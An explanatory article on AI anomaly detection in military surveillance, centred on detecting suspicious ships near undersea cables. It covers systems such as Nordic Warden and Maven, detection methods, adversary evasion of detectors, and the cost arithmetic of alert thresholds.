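# AI Anomaly Detection and Human Judgment in Military Decisions

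## What the machine does and what the commander does

Anomaly detection software finds observations that do not fit an established pattern. Banks use it on card payments, factories on machine vibrations, and armed forces on ship and aircraft tracks, satellite images and intercepted signals. The software compares each new observation with a model of what is normal and passes the unusual ones to a person, who works out what they mean and what, if anything, to do about them. This is usually described as machines finding anomalies and humans judging them, but analysts disagree about whether that description is accurate in a busy headquarters.

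### The ship near the cable

A hypothetical naval watch centre receives 20,000 vessel tracks a day. Each track records one ship's path, mostly from positions that the ship broadcasts by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). At two in the morning, a cargo ship slows from twelve knots to three about a mile from an undersea cable, and stays slow. The software compares its track with the pattern of life for that stretch of water. A pattern of life is the recorded routine of a place, vessel or person, used as a baseline for spotting change. The software then gives the track an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from normal. The score exceeds the alert threshold, the level above which the system shows an observation to a person, so the ship appears on an analyst's screen. The analyst investigates, and a commander then decides whether to send a patrol vessel to look.

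This invented case has a close real counterpart. In January 2025 the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European countries, announced that it had switched on a system called Nordic Warden. Estlink2, an undersea power cable in the Baltic, had been damaged on Christmas Day, and the Finnish authorities suggested that a tanker might have caused it. According to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, the software uses AIS and other data to calculate the risk posed by each vessel entering one of 22 areas of interest, including parts of the English Channel and the Baltic. When it identifies a potential risk, it tracks the ship in real time and sends a warning to the member nations and NATO allies.

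Cables draw this attention because they are flimsy and important. MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, says that internet traffic and financial transactions depend on cables no thicker than a garden hose. It also describes a Russian exercise near Svalbard in which deep-sea submersibles rehearsed disabling the cables without leaving traces.

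### Four claims about one ship

So far, the ship on the analyst's screen is only an anomaly. People easily start using stronger words for it, but each of those words needs evidence that the alert does not contain.

An *anomaly* is an observation that departs from a model of what is normal. For example, a ship's track is anomalous if the ship slows below nine knots in a lane where ships rarely do. The computer already has the evidence for this, because it has both the track and the model. The track is still anomalous if the ship slowed for a harmless reason, such as the crew clearing a fouled propeller.

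Calling the ship a *threat* means claiming that it could do harm and that someone aboard either intends to or is careless enough to do it by accident. Nordic Warden's remit covers both sabotage and extreme negligence. Speed data cannot settle whether the ship is a threat, so the analyst wants to know whether the anchor is down, who owns the ship, where else it has loitered and how the master responds on the radio.

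A *target* is something that a person with authority has chosen to use force against, after establishing what it is and that the law permits the attack. The evidence must cover its identity, its legal status and the likely harm to others. Even a proven threat may not qualify as a target. A civilian tanker that drags its anchor towards a cable in peacetime threatens the cable, but a navy can respond in many ways without attacking the ship.

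*Operational significance* is what an observation means for the mission, the law and the next decision, and it depends on facts outside the track. If the cable is the only link to an island garrison, the slow ship matters a great deal even if its crew is innocent, because an accidental break would also cut the link. The same ship with the same score would hardly matter if the cable had gone out of service last spring.

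The later claims can be true even when the first is false. A crew that intended to cut the cable might approach it at an ordinary speed on an ordinary route and produce no anomaly. That would be a miss, the absence of an alert on something that mattered. An alert on the ship with the fouled propeller is a false alarm. The number of each kind of error depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all observations that are truly of concern, whether or not they trigger an alert. Among 20,000 daily tracks, the share of ships about to damage a cable is tiny.

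### Taking a decision apart

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Data provide information about the world. Prediction, in the statistical sense, uses available information to fill in what is missing, so it includes recognising what a thing is as well as forecasting what it will do. Judgment determines what is valuable, which economists call specifying the payoffs. Action carries out the choice. The military's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is much the same cycle. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, uses rain to illustrate the difference between prediction and judgment. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to judge whether getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella.

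The same separation applies to the patrol. Let *p* be the probability that the ship will damage the cable if nobody intervenes, *L* the loss that a patrol would prevent, and *C* the cost of sending one. The patrol is worth sending when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the staff value the cable at fifty times the cost of a patrol, the break-even probability is 2 per cent, and an estimate of 3 per cent justifies sending the vessel. But suppose the vessel is also guarding a port, and the commander judges that this doubles the cost of sending it away. The break-even probability rises to 4 per cent and the vessel stays, even though the predicted probability of damage is still 3 per cent.

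The anomaly score measures distance from normal, not *p*, the probability of harm. In the watch centre, the analyst makes the further inference from the score to *p*.

Judgment does not always have to wait for the prediction. Where people can define in advance the conditions for an action, Goldfarb and Lindsay point out, one act of judgment can govern a large number of cases, and full automation becomes possible. They expect this mostly in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals clear. Where goals are clear but data are poor, automation is risky, and their example is a weapon that fires on the wrong people. Where data are plentiful but the judgment is hard, as in much of intelligence and planning, they expect people and machines to work together, with a lot of human effort going into guiding and auditing the machine. Strategy and command have poor data and hard judgments,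 and there they give humans the advantage. (From this scheme Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes human judgment more valuable in war.)

The watch centre does not fit neatly into any one of these categories, because it has a great deal of data on ordinary shipping but very few records of ships that cut cables on purpose. Software can therefore learn what normal traffic looks like but very little about sabotage. That is a good reason to have it look for departures from normal, and it is also why a person has to do most of the work after it finds one.

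An older scheme comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It lists four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A system can automate each one to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Designers are to judge these choices mainly by their effect on human performance, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and how serious the consequences are.

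| Goldfarb and Lindsay | Parasuraman and colleagues | In the watch centre |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Acquiring information | Receivers collect 20,000 tracks a day, almost without human help |
| Prediction | Analysing information | Software scores every track; the analyst works out what the flagged ship is doing |
| Judgment | Selecting a decision | The commander weighs the cable against other uses of the patrol vessel |
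| Action | Carrying it out | A crew sails |

The third row pairs two terms that differ in meaning, since economists use "judgment" for setting the values and engineers use "selection" for picking an option. Suppose the navy upgrades the software so that it lists three responses to the slow ship and ranks them. The upgrade automates part of the selection, using values that somebody entered months earlier, but the commander still gives the order. Saying that "a human decides" in such a system is true but conveys very little, so it is more useful to ask how far along each of the four scales the system sits. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. In the navy's case, an officer who used to scan a chart now manages a queue of alerts.

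### Why armed forces want the pairing

Looking at 20,000 tracks for one minute each takes 333 hours, the equivalent of fourteen people working for 24 hours without a break. Few navies would assign that many people, and the UK government presents Nordic Warden as a way to watch large areas of sea with comparatively few resources. Goldfarb and Lindsay trace this general problem to the growth of surveillance and reconnaissance, which produced more information than staffs could interpret. In their account, armed forces first mechanised action with vehicles and long-range fire, then automated data collection, and are now automating prediction to cope with the resulting data. In an interview with Georgia Tech, Lindsay asked when judgment will be automated too, and whether parts of it cannot be.

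AI has a similar appeal higher up the chain of command. According to *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), interest is especially strong at the operational level of war, where commanders must quickly combine a great deal of information to make life-and-death decisions.

The pairing is also meant to add speed without giving up human control. Software does the searching, which is slow for people, and a person makes the decision. The Pentagon relies on this division when questioned. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself."

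In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject the presumption behind that promise. They argue that the software frames the choice before a person considers it, even when that person formally authorises the act. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, describes the same effect more mildly: "Human agency is not displaced, but it is conditioned." Both arguments concern how such systems work, and the technical failures that Rosen and Anderson-Samways list come from experiments with advanced models. This is good reason to think that the promise can fail, but a much weaker basis for saying how often it does.

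The analyst can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the radio log explains why a ship is slow, but the analyst escalates anyway because the score is high. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. For example, an analyst who has seen many alerts caused by fouled propellers dismisses the alert for the one ship with its anchor down.

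### Advice and weapons

The watch centre's software is a decision-support system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses that term for computerized tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. Palantir built the Maven Smart System for the US military to fuse sensor and intelligence data and support targeting. It is also a decision-support system, but its outputs are much closer to the use of force.

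The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, as quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon's classification depends on more than its engineering. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly complete a whole mission by themselves, though the company said in 2023 that they wait for an operator to make the final decision.

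The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Suppose the watch centre acquires a robot boat. If the boat is unarmed and sails out by itself to photograph the slow ship, the directive does not apply. If it carries a gun and can choose a ship and fire, the directive applies, and with some exceptions senior officials must approve the boat before development and again before fielding. The directive's text does not cover software that only gives a commander a ranked list of ships to attack, even though people may die if the commander acts on it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to close this gap.

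The text may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Outside the Pentagon, the more common phrase is "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand a use of force, be able to influence it and answer for it. Governments and lawyers disagree about its exact meaning.

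### Decisions that come before the alert

By the time the slow ship reaches the analyst's screen, people have already made several decisions about it without knowing that it existed.

People choose which data the machine analyses. A watch that relies on AIS covers only ships that broadcast, so the watch centre could process all 20,000 tracks without error and still miss a submersible of the kind Russia exercised near Svalbard, which broadcasts nothing. People also choose where to look, as the planners of Nordic Warden did when they settled on 22 areas.

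People choose the baseline the software uses to score a ship's behavior. Three knots is unusual for a cargo ship in a shipping lane but routine for a trawler, so the score depends on whether the software compares the ship with all traffic, with other cargo ships or with its own past voyages. Nordic Warden's operators also registered specific vessels from Russia's shadow fleet, the tankers it uses to evade sanctions on its oil, for close monitoring near key areas. They decided which ships deserved suspicion before the system analyzed any movements.

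Somebody also chose the threshold for flagging a ship. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the brief by Probasco and colleagues, advises commanders to prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change, so the threshold is as much a matter for commanders as for technicians. If one track in a hundred crosses it, the analyst receives 200 ships a day, or about one every seven minutes. If one in a thousand does, the analyst receives 20, and the ship near the cable may not be among them.

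## Teaching a system what is normal and finding what departs from it

Engineers compute the anomaly score of the slow ship near the cable in four steps. They collect past tracks, turn each track into a few numbers, fit a model to those numbers, and measure how far each new ship's track is from the model. None of these steps requires examples of sabotage, and the same steps work for satellite images and sonar.

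### A lane with two measurements

At sea, the data comes mostly from AIS messages, in which a ship reports its identity, position, speed and course, along with a status such as "at anchor" or "engaged in fishing". Much of this data is unusable. In *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, a study of cargo ships in the Baltic, Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026) removed records with unrealistic speeds, resampled every voyage at five-minute intervals and dropped trips that lasted under two hours or covered less than 20 kilometres. This left 858 voyages from two years of traffic.

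The engineers then choose features, the measurements that represent the whole track. Suppose they use only a ship's speed and its distance from the centre line of an invented shipping lane, with distances positive toward the shore and negative toward the sea. Past ships averaged 14 knots, with a standard deviation of 2 knots. (Standard deviation measures spread. In bell-shaped data, about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average.) The ships' average position was on the centre line, with a standard deviation of 1.5 km. These two averages and two standard deviations make up the entire model of normal.

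A new ship passes at 6 knots, 3 km closer to the shore than average. Its speed score is (6 − 14)/2 = −4, or four standard deviations below average, and its position score is 3/1.5 = 2. If speed and position are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other, the combined score is √((−4)² + 2²) ≈ 4.5. If both also follow a bell curve exactly, about one ship in 22,000 would score that high by chance. Squaring removes the minus sign, so a ship doing 22 knots at the same spot would also score 4.5.

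In practice speed and position are rarely independent. Ships closer to the shore may slow down for harbour traffic, for example, giving a correlation of −0.6 between speed and shoreward distance. The usual correction is the Mahalanobis distance, *d*, which for two features is

*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two scores and ρ is the correlation between them.

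| Ship | Speed score | Position score | Distance if independent | Distance if correlation is −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 knots, 3 km shoreward | −4 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 knots, 3 km seaward | −4 | −2 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 knots, 1.5 km shoreward | −2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The slow ship near the shore becomes slightly less strange, because ships there tend to be slow. The slow ship on the seaward side becomes much stranger, because the ships around it are moving faster than average. A model that ignored the correlation would treat the two ships alike.

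A detector that uses only two numbers per ship will still miss a great deal. A cargo ship that crosses the same cable six times in a night might have an ordinary speed and position at every moment, even though the sequence is odd. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026), a survey, lists five patterns that detectors look for in AIS data: leaving the usual route, unexpected activity, late arrival in port, two vessels coming close together, and entry into a forbidden zone. Detecting the last hardly requires statistics, since a map and a simple rule are enough.

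### Four ways to model normal

The lane example is a density model, which scores a ship by how rare its combination of measurements was in past traffic. Larger versions divide the sea into cells and fit separate curves to each. These models are quick to run and easy to inspect. In the independent case, speed contributed 16 of the first ship's 20 squared points, so an analyst can see at once what was odd about it. But somebody has to choose the right features, and with dozens of features, even a year of traffic contains almost no examples of most combinations.

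An autoencoder reduces the need to choose features by hand. It is a neural network that compresses each track into a short code and then rebuilds the track from that code. Training on mostly ordinary traffic makes the network better at rebuilding ordinary tracks than strange ones, so the squared rebuilding error can serve as the anomaly score. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) tests this on fishing vessels, using data that four satellites collected in 2020. Each track has 50 messages of six numbers each, and the network compresses those 300 numbers to 75.

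In that study, the choice of comparison group strongly affected which tracks were flagged. With one alert threshold for all vessels, set at the average error plus five standard deviations, the detector flagged 234 of 108,220 test tracks. With a separate threshold for each combination of vessel type and declared status, it flagged 292. Only 156 tracks appeared on both lists. The paper favours the second list, which is reasonable because the detector has more trouble reconstructing the track of a boat drifting on a current than one sailing in a straight line, so the drifting boat needs a more lenient threshold. But nobody had labelled the tracks, so it is unknown how many alerts on either list were correct.

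The thresholds also look stricter than they are. They are based on the assumption that errors roughly follow a bell curve, in which a value five standard deviations above average occurs about once in 3.5 million. At that rate, the test set should have produced no alerts, but it produced hundreds. Some of those tracks may be odd, but most of the alerts probably occurred because large errors are much more common than the curve implies. The "one ship in 22,000" figure in the lane example may be unreliable for the same reason.

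Trajectory prediction uses a ship's own recent movement as the baseline. The software forecasts where the ship will be in, for example, ten minutes, then scores the gap between the forecast and the ship's reported position. A ship at 14 knots covers about 4.3 km in that time. If it slows to 6 knots, it covers less than 2 km, and the gap of about 2.5 km can raise an alert within minutes of the change, which makes prediction useful for live monitoring. *AIS-LLM* (2025) combines trajectory prediction with anomaly detection and collision warnings in one system. A gradual change is harder to catch because each new forecast starts from the latest speed. If a captain slows by half a knot every ten minutes, the gap stays within about 150 metres.

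None of this helps with a ship that broadcasts nothing, or with a building, but analysts can use change detection between satellite images for both. The software aligns two images of the same place, corrects for differences in light and season, and scores the differences that remain. Radar images allow this at night and through cloud. The method suits fixed sites such as ports and barracks, where most of the scene should stay the same, but fresh snow and a parked convoy both count as changes. It also detects only changes that happened between the dates of the two images. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) mentions a wall near a school in Minab, Iran, that appeared between 2013 and 2016. Comparing images from 2020 and 2025 would not reveal that wall as a change.

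Some designers also want to compare images with other kinds of evidence. *Multi-Modal Battlefield Anomaly Detection for AI-Enabled Situational Awareness* proposes, without test results, software that would flag a site when written reports describe routine conditions but the imagery shows unusual troop movements.

### Recognising known objects

Object recognition starts from labels instead of ordinary data. People mark thousands of tanks or launchers in images, and engineers train a network to find more of them. The network outputs a name and a confidence score, which is much more useful to a commander than "unusual". Recognition is usually the better tool when an armed force knows what it is looking for and has plenty of examples.

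Cable sabotage meets neither condition. Eric Pouliquen, who directs NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE), said in a video from NATO (2025) that each recent act of sabotage had been different, and contrasted the apparent explosion at the Nord Stream gas pipelines with the dragging of anchors across cables. A system trained to recognise such explosions would have been useless against dragged anchors. A model of normal shipping might detect both, provided that the saboteurs' ship does something unusual that a sensor can pick up.

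Maven is the best-known military use of recognition. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over the imagery side of the programme in 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as software that detects and identifies objects in images and video. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, an early version for drone video identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into its combat trials.

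Maven scored lower in later tests, which Bloomberg reported in February 2024 and *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* summarises. It identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Bloomberg put its accuracy below 30 per cent in bad conditions such as snow. The early trial used different tasks and images, so the lower scores do not establish a decline. Image models have also improved enormously since early 2024, so the 60 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of the current system's accuracy. The drop in bad weather is worth checking for in any new version, because an enemy can choose to move when it snows.

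### A trial on Baltic cargo ships

Oliva and colleagues tried something between the two approaches. They trained a classifier to separate normal voyages from abnormal ones, as in recognition, but they had no real examples of abnormal voyages, so they had to make artificial ones.

To model normal behavior, they first placed 2,284 points on the water and joined nearby points wherever a straight line between them stayed clear of land, making a network of possible routes. Software can then divide the length of a ship's actual path by the length of the shortest path through the network. A ratio near one means the voyage was direct, and a higher ratio means the ship took a detour. Other features measure how much the ship's speed and heading vary, how long it spends near a submarine cable, and how fast it goes there.

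The team treated the 858 real voyages as normal and created 858 abnormal ones by bending the route into waves, nudging the ship in random directions, distorting the track with an autoencoder, or roughly doubling the ship's speed near a cable. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 70 per cent of the voyages and held back 20 per cent for the final test.

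| | Flagged | Not flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 real voyages | 38 | 134 | 22% false alarms |
| 171 manufactured anomalies | 122 | 49 | 29% misses |

When the classifier scored one voyage of each kind, it gave the manufactured one the higher score about 84 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance, but at this setting a watch centre with 20,000 mostly innocent tracks a day would receive more than 4,000 false alarms.

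The manufactured anomalies are a bigger problem than the error rates. The cable anomalies all involve ships speeding up, whereas a ship dragging an anchor would normally slow down. The classifier may therefore have learned to associate the wrong behaviour with danger, and its 71 per cent detection rate could overstate or understate how well it would detect real sabotage. Several features also describe the whole voyage, so a live version would have to work with incomplete voyages. Oliva and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the results a "controlled stress test", ask for independent real anomalies, and say that without a comparison model they cannot isolate what the route network contributes.

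Other researchers face the same shortage. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) also creates its own anomalies, using a language model to help judge which ones are plausible. The survey of maritime methods attributes the shortage to a lack of large public datasets, which has led much of the research to rely on restricted military data that outsiders cannot check.

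Ordinary traffic often sets off detectors even when no artificial anomalies have been added to the data. *Federated Learning and Trajectory Compression for Enhanced AIS Coverage* (2025) applies a detector trained on a year of Danish traffic to a single day, 3 July 2018. It flagged 5,920 of 168,829 records, or 3.5 per cent, but those records came from 72 of the 94 vessels. An alert system that sent each flagged record to an analyst would have put about three quarters of the ships under suspicion. Most of the flagged records came in runs, so part of the remedy is to count each run as one event. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Movement Data* (2025) groups one vessel's unusual records into a single event when no more than a minute separates them.

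### Nordic Warden and its successor

The UK government's announcement does not specify how Nordic Warden calculates risk, so the system could use any of the methods above. It also has a register of shadow-fleet tankers, which is not a form of anomaly detection because a registered ship gets attention even if it sails exactly like its neighbours. The register can therefore flag ships that a model of normal behaviour would miss, but only if somebody already suspects them.

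The Joint Expeditionary Force used the name Nordic Warden before the January 2025 activation, first in December 2023 for a multinational effort to protect undersea infrastructure and again when it repeated the effort in June 2024. According to the Joint Expeditionary Force's *JEF Response Option NORDIC WARDEN* (2024), the second round involved 28 ships and six aircraft, which tracked 33 vessels of interest and led to 99 shared intelligence reports. The UK government dates the first trial of the warning system to the same summer. There was about one ship or aircraft for each vessel of interest, so the patrols could not have kept up with a much longer list of alerts.

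Britain later handed the system over to NATO under Baltic Sentry, the alliance's operation to protect infrastructure in the Baltic, according to Coaker (2026), *Seas and Oceans*, a defence minister's written answer to a parliamentary question. NATO also has its own tool, Mainsail, which NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Mainsail* (2025) describes as a platform for pattern-of-life analysis that draws on satellite imagery, sonar and underwater sensors. Staff at NATO's centre for undersea infrastructure use it every day and receive real-time alerts on anomalous vessels, according to NATO CMRE's *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations*, which still calls it an operational prototype. In 2025 the developers worked on these users' requests for more data sources, replay of vessel tracks and better management of alerts. Regional allies act on the alerts; according to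 Naval News' *NATO moves to enhance CUI surveillance activity in Baltic Sea*, NATO identifies suspicious vessels and helps these allies decide how to handle them.

It is hard to tell how well these systems work, because the official descriptions of Nordic Warden and Mainsail contain no rates of false alarms or misses. The Moscow Times' *NATO detects no malign damage to Baltic Sea infrastructure since January* (2025) relays an encouraging official statement, but the lack of damage could also be due to luck or to patrols, which could deter attackers even if the software were mediocre. Captain Niels Markussen, who directs the NATO centre, credited NATO's presence with a deterrent effect in testimony to a British parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

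### Changes in routine, bad sensors and gaps

A model of normal goes out of date, which engineers call drift. Suppose a new speed limit lowers the average in the invented lane from 14 knots to 11, with the same spread as before. Ships below 10 knots rise from about 2 per cent of the traffic to 31 per cent, but the old model still gives them all a speed score below −2. A sudden change like this is fairly easy to spot because alerts jump on many unrelated ships in one area from one date. Gradual changes, such as seasonal fishing or the slow construction of a wind farm, are harder to notice, so engineers need to follow the scores of all ships over time, not only the flagged ones. The Baltic study used voyages from 2017 to 2019 and a fixed route network, and Oliva and colleagues suggest adding seasonal traffic, wind and storms.

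Sensors create anomalies of their own. When somebody jams satellite navigation, ships can report false positions, and a prediction model will register enormous gaps between the predicted and reported positions. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) points out that deep-learning detectors do little to distinguish such interference from a faulty sensor on one ship or a fault in the radio link. Most also examine one ship at a time, so they miss the clearest sign of jamming, which is that many ships in an area show errors at the same time. Underwater data can be even worse. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral thesis by a former naval officer, draws on studies including one in which models for sonar images failed because the sensor data were poor. Vasankari concludes that data hold back military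 AI more than algorithms do.

Gaps in coverage are more dangerous, because they produce no alert. The government told Parliament in March 2025 that coastal radar covers only about 22 per cent of the UK's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles out where the UK has economic rights. For the rest, the UK depends largely on AIS, which a crew can switch off. Satellite reception of AIS is patchy even when the crew leaves it on. In the cleaned training data of the autoencoder study, one in a hundred intervals between messages was longer than about two hours and 38 minutes, enough time for a ship at 14 knots to travel 37 nautical miles.

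The signs of a gap are tracks that stop and restart, and radar or satellite contacts with no matching broadcast. Finding unmatched contacts requires combining the sources, and Markussen told the committee that getting satellite, radar and AIS pictures into one view was still a challenge. A surface picture would help little against the submersible operation near Svalbard, which *NATO allies foil Russian subsea cable sabotage plot* (McFarlane and Slattery, 2026) attributes to GUGI, Moscow's directorate for undersea warfare. NATO is therefore adding underwater listening. In a 2025 sea trial, NATO CMRE used a single underwater microphone to estimate the ranges of several ships from their noise. Janes reports that CMRE researchers are also studying the sound of an anchor hitting the seabed, which would make one form of sabotage a known event that software can recognise.

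### An opponent who studies the baseline

The simplest way for a crew to deceive the system is to behave normally. In the invented lane, a crew with bad intentions could pass at 10 knots, 1.5 km towards the shore, and score 2.0 with the correlation included. Even if the traffic were perfectly bell-shaped, about one innocent ship in eight would score at least that high. Speed and position alone don't distinguish this crew from innocent ones, and a better statistical model of those two features would not change that. The watch needs another source of evidence, such as ownership records or the sound of an anchor.

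Crews can also lie about the context. The autoencoder study gives the example of two fishing vessels with nearly identical tracks, one reporting that it is fishing and the other claiming to be under way. A detector that compares movement with declared status can catch this mismatch, but it will not catch a crew that chooses a false status to fit its movements.

A patient opponent can gradually change what the model treats as normal. According to HM Government, the Russian spy ship *Yantar* loitered over British undersea infrastructure several times in the months before March 2025. If engineers refit the model on recent traffic, as they ordinarily do to correct for drift, each visit makes the next look a little less unusual. One precaution is to keep an older model running beside the new one and have an analyst examine ships that get a high anomaly score from the older model but a low one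 from the new model. Some of these ships will have changed their routines for innocent reasons.

The opposite tactic is to flood the system with anomalies. Twenty fishing boats could stop above different cables on the same night, or a transmitter could broadcast AIS tracks for ships that do not exist. Analysts would have to check each alert, and if commanders raised the alert threshold to reduce the number, the system might miss the ship that mattered. A burst of near-identical alerts is one sign of flooding. Radar can also expose false tracks, because a ship that does not exist returns no echo.

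Alert logs don't record the threats a system misses, so the most direct way to count misses is to stage threats and see how many go undetected. NATO could use its research ship *Alliance*, which Janes reports has played a suspicious vessel near undersea infrastructure during Baltic trials. A harder test would be to have the crew approach a cable while trying to look innocent.

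## Setting the alert threshold

An anomaly score has no natural cut-off. Ships in the invented lane scored 2.0, 4.0 and 6.8, and the statistics don't determine which of them an analyst should see. That depends on how a navy weighs wasting an analyst's time against losing a cable, so the choice is a matter for command. But the threshold is often a software setting that a technician or contractor may have chosen.

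### From costs to a cut-off

Suppose the watch centre knows *p*, the probability that a particular ship is of real concern. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. An alert wastes effort only if the ship is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Leaving the ship off the screen does damage only if the ship is of concern, so the expected cost of that is *p* × *M*. The alert is the cheaper choice when

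*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should show the analyst every ship with more than a 1 per cent chance of being a real concern. Most of those ships may well be harmless, but that alone wouldn't mean the threshold was wrong.

The earlier break-even rule for the patrol, *C*/*L*, comes from the same formula. A wasted patrol costs *C*. Failing to send a needed patrol costs *L*, minus the *C* the navy saves by staying in port. So *M* is *L* − *C*, and the fraction becomes *C*/*L*.

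The right threshold depends on what happens after the alert. A false alarm on a screen takes an analyst ten minutes to check, while one that sends out a patrol vessel uses far more time and money, so the threshold for alerting an analyst should be lower than the threshold for sending a vessel. If the software lists people to attack, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did, a false alarm can kill an innocent person, and a ratio of 99 to 1 in favour of alerting would be indefensible.

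The formula can also be used backwards to find how bad an existing cut-off assumes a false alarm is compared with a miss, which is useful when nobody remembers why the cut-off was chosen. If the score is a true probability, a cut-off of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad. A cut-off of 0.7 implies that a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss, which few commanders guarding a cable would accept. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on computer security alerts, reports that raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 in a simulation reduced false alarms but greatly increased misses.

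The rule assumes that an alert prevents the loss. If the patrol arrives in time after only half of alerts, an alert is worth half as much and the 1 per cent cut-off rises to about 2 per cent. The rule also needs a probability, but the software produces a score. Engineers can convert scores to probabilities by checking how often past cases with a given score turned out to be real, but a navy with hardly any records of sabotage can't do this reliably.

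A false-alarm budget avoids the conversion. The commander decides how many false alarms the staff can handle, and engineers choose the threshold that catches the most real cases within that limit. Measuring false alarms requires only ordinary traffic, which the watch centre has in abundance. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) uses this approach for a system that warns drivers of hidden hazards, and it shows why the budget should be in units that people can picture. Allowing false alarms in 1 per cent of the time windows sounds strict, but it produced 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. (The test had only about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so the 58 represents about six actual alarms.)

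### Ten ships in 20,000

Suppose ten of the watch centre's 20,000 daily tracks belong to ships of real concern, a base rate of 0.05 per cent. A lenient threshold catches 95 per cent of those ships and flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, while a strict threshold catches 80 per cent and flags 0.1 per cent. Each alert takes ten minutes to investigate.

| Daily average | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
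| Ships of concern flagged | 9.5 | 8 |
| Harmless ships flagged | 200 | 20 |
| Total alerts | 209 | 28 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4.5% | 29% |
| Ships of concern missed | 0.5 | 2 |
| Analyst time | 35 hours | under 5 hours |

More than 95 per cent of the alerts at the lenient threshold are false, even though the software has 95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms, because harmless ships outnumber the others by 1,999 to 1. Ignoring that ratio and expecting most alerts to be right is the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the point to computer security and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. The same is true of the ships. Raising detection from 95 to 100 per cent would lift the share of real alerts only from 4.5 to 4.8 per cent, whereas cutting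 false alarms to 0.1 per cent with detection still at 95 would lift it to 32. Cutting false alarms without reducing detection takes a better model or better data, because moving the threshold only trades one error for the other.

Each day, the lenient setting finds 1.5 more ships than the strict one but raises 180 more false alarms, or 120 for each extra ship. It is therefore worth using only if a miss is more than 120 times as bad as a false alarm. Given the same accuracy figures, a commander who considers a miss 99 times as bad should choose the strict setting, and one who considers it 200 times as bad should choose the lenient one.

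This comparison assumes that somebody investigates every alert. If the watch centre has one analyst on duty around the clock and each alert takes ten minutes, the centre can investigate 144 a day, leaving about 65 of the lenient setting's 209 alerts unread. If the analyst takes them in random order, the unread alerts will include about three ships of concern, in addition to the half a ship a day that the software misses. The lenient setting then overlooks about 3.5 ships a day, compared with two at the strict setting, so lowering a threshold without adding staff can cause a watch to miss more ships.

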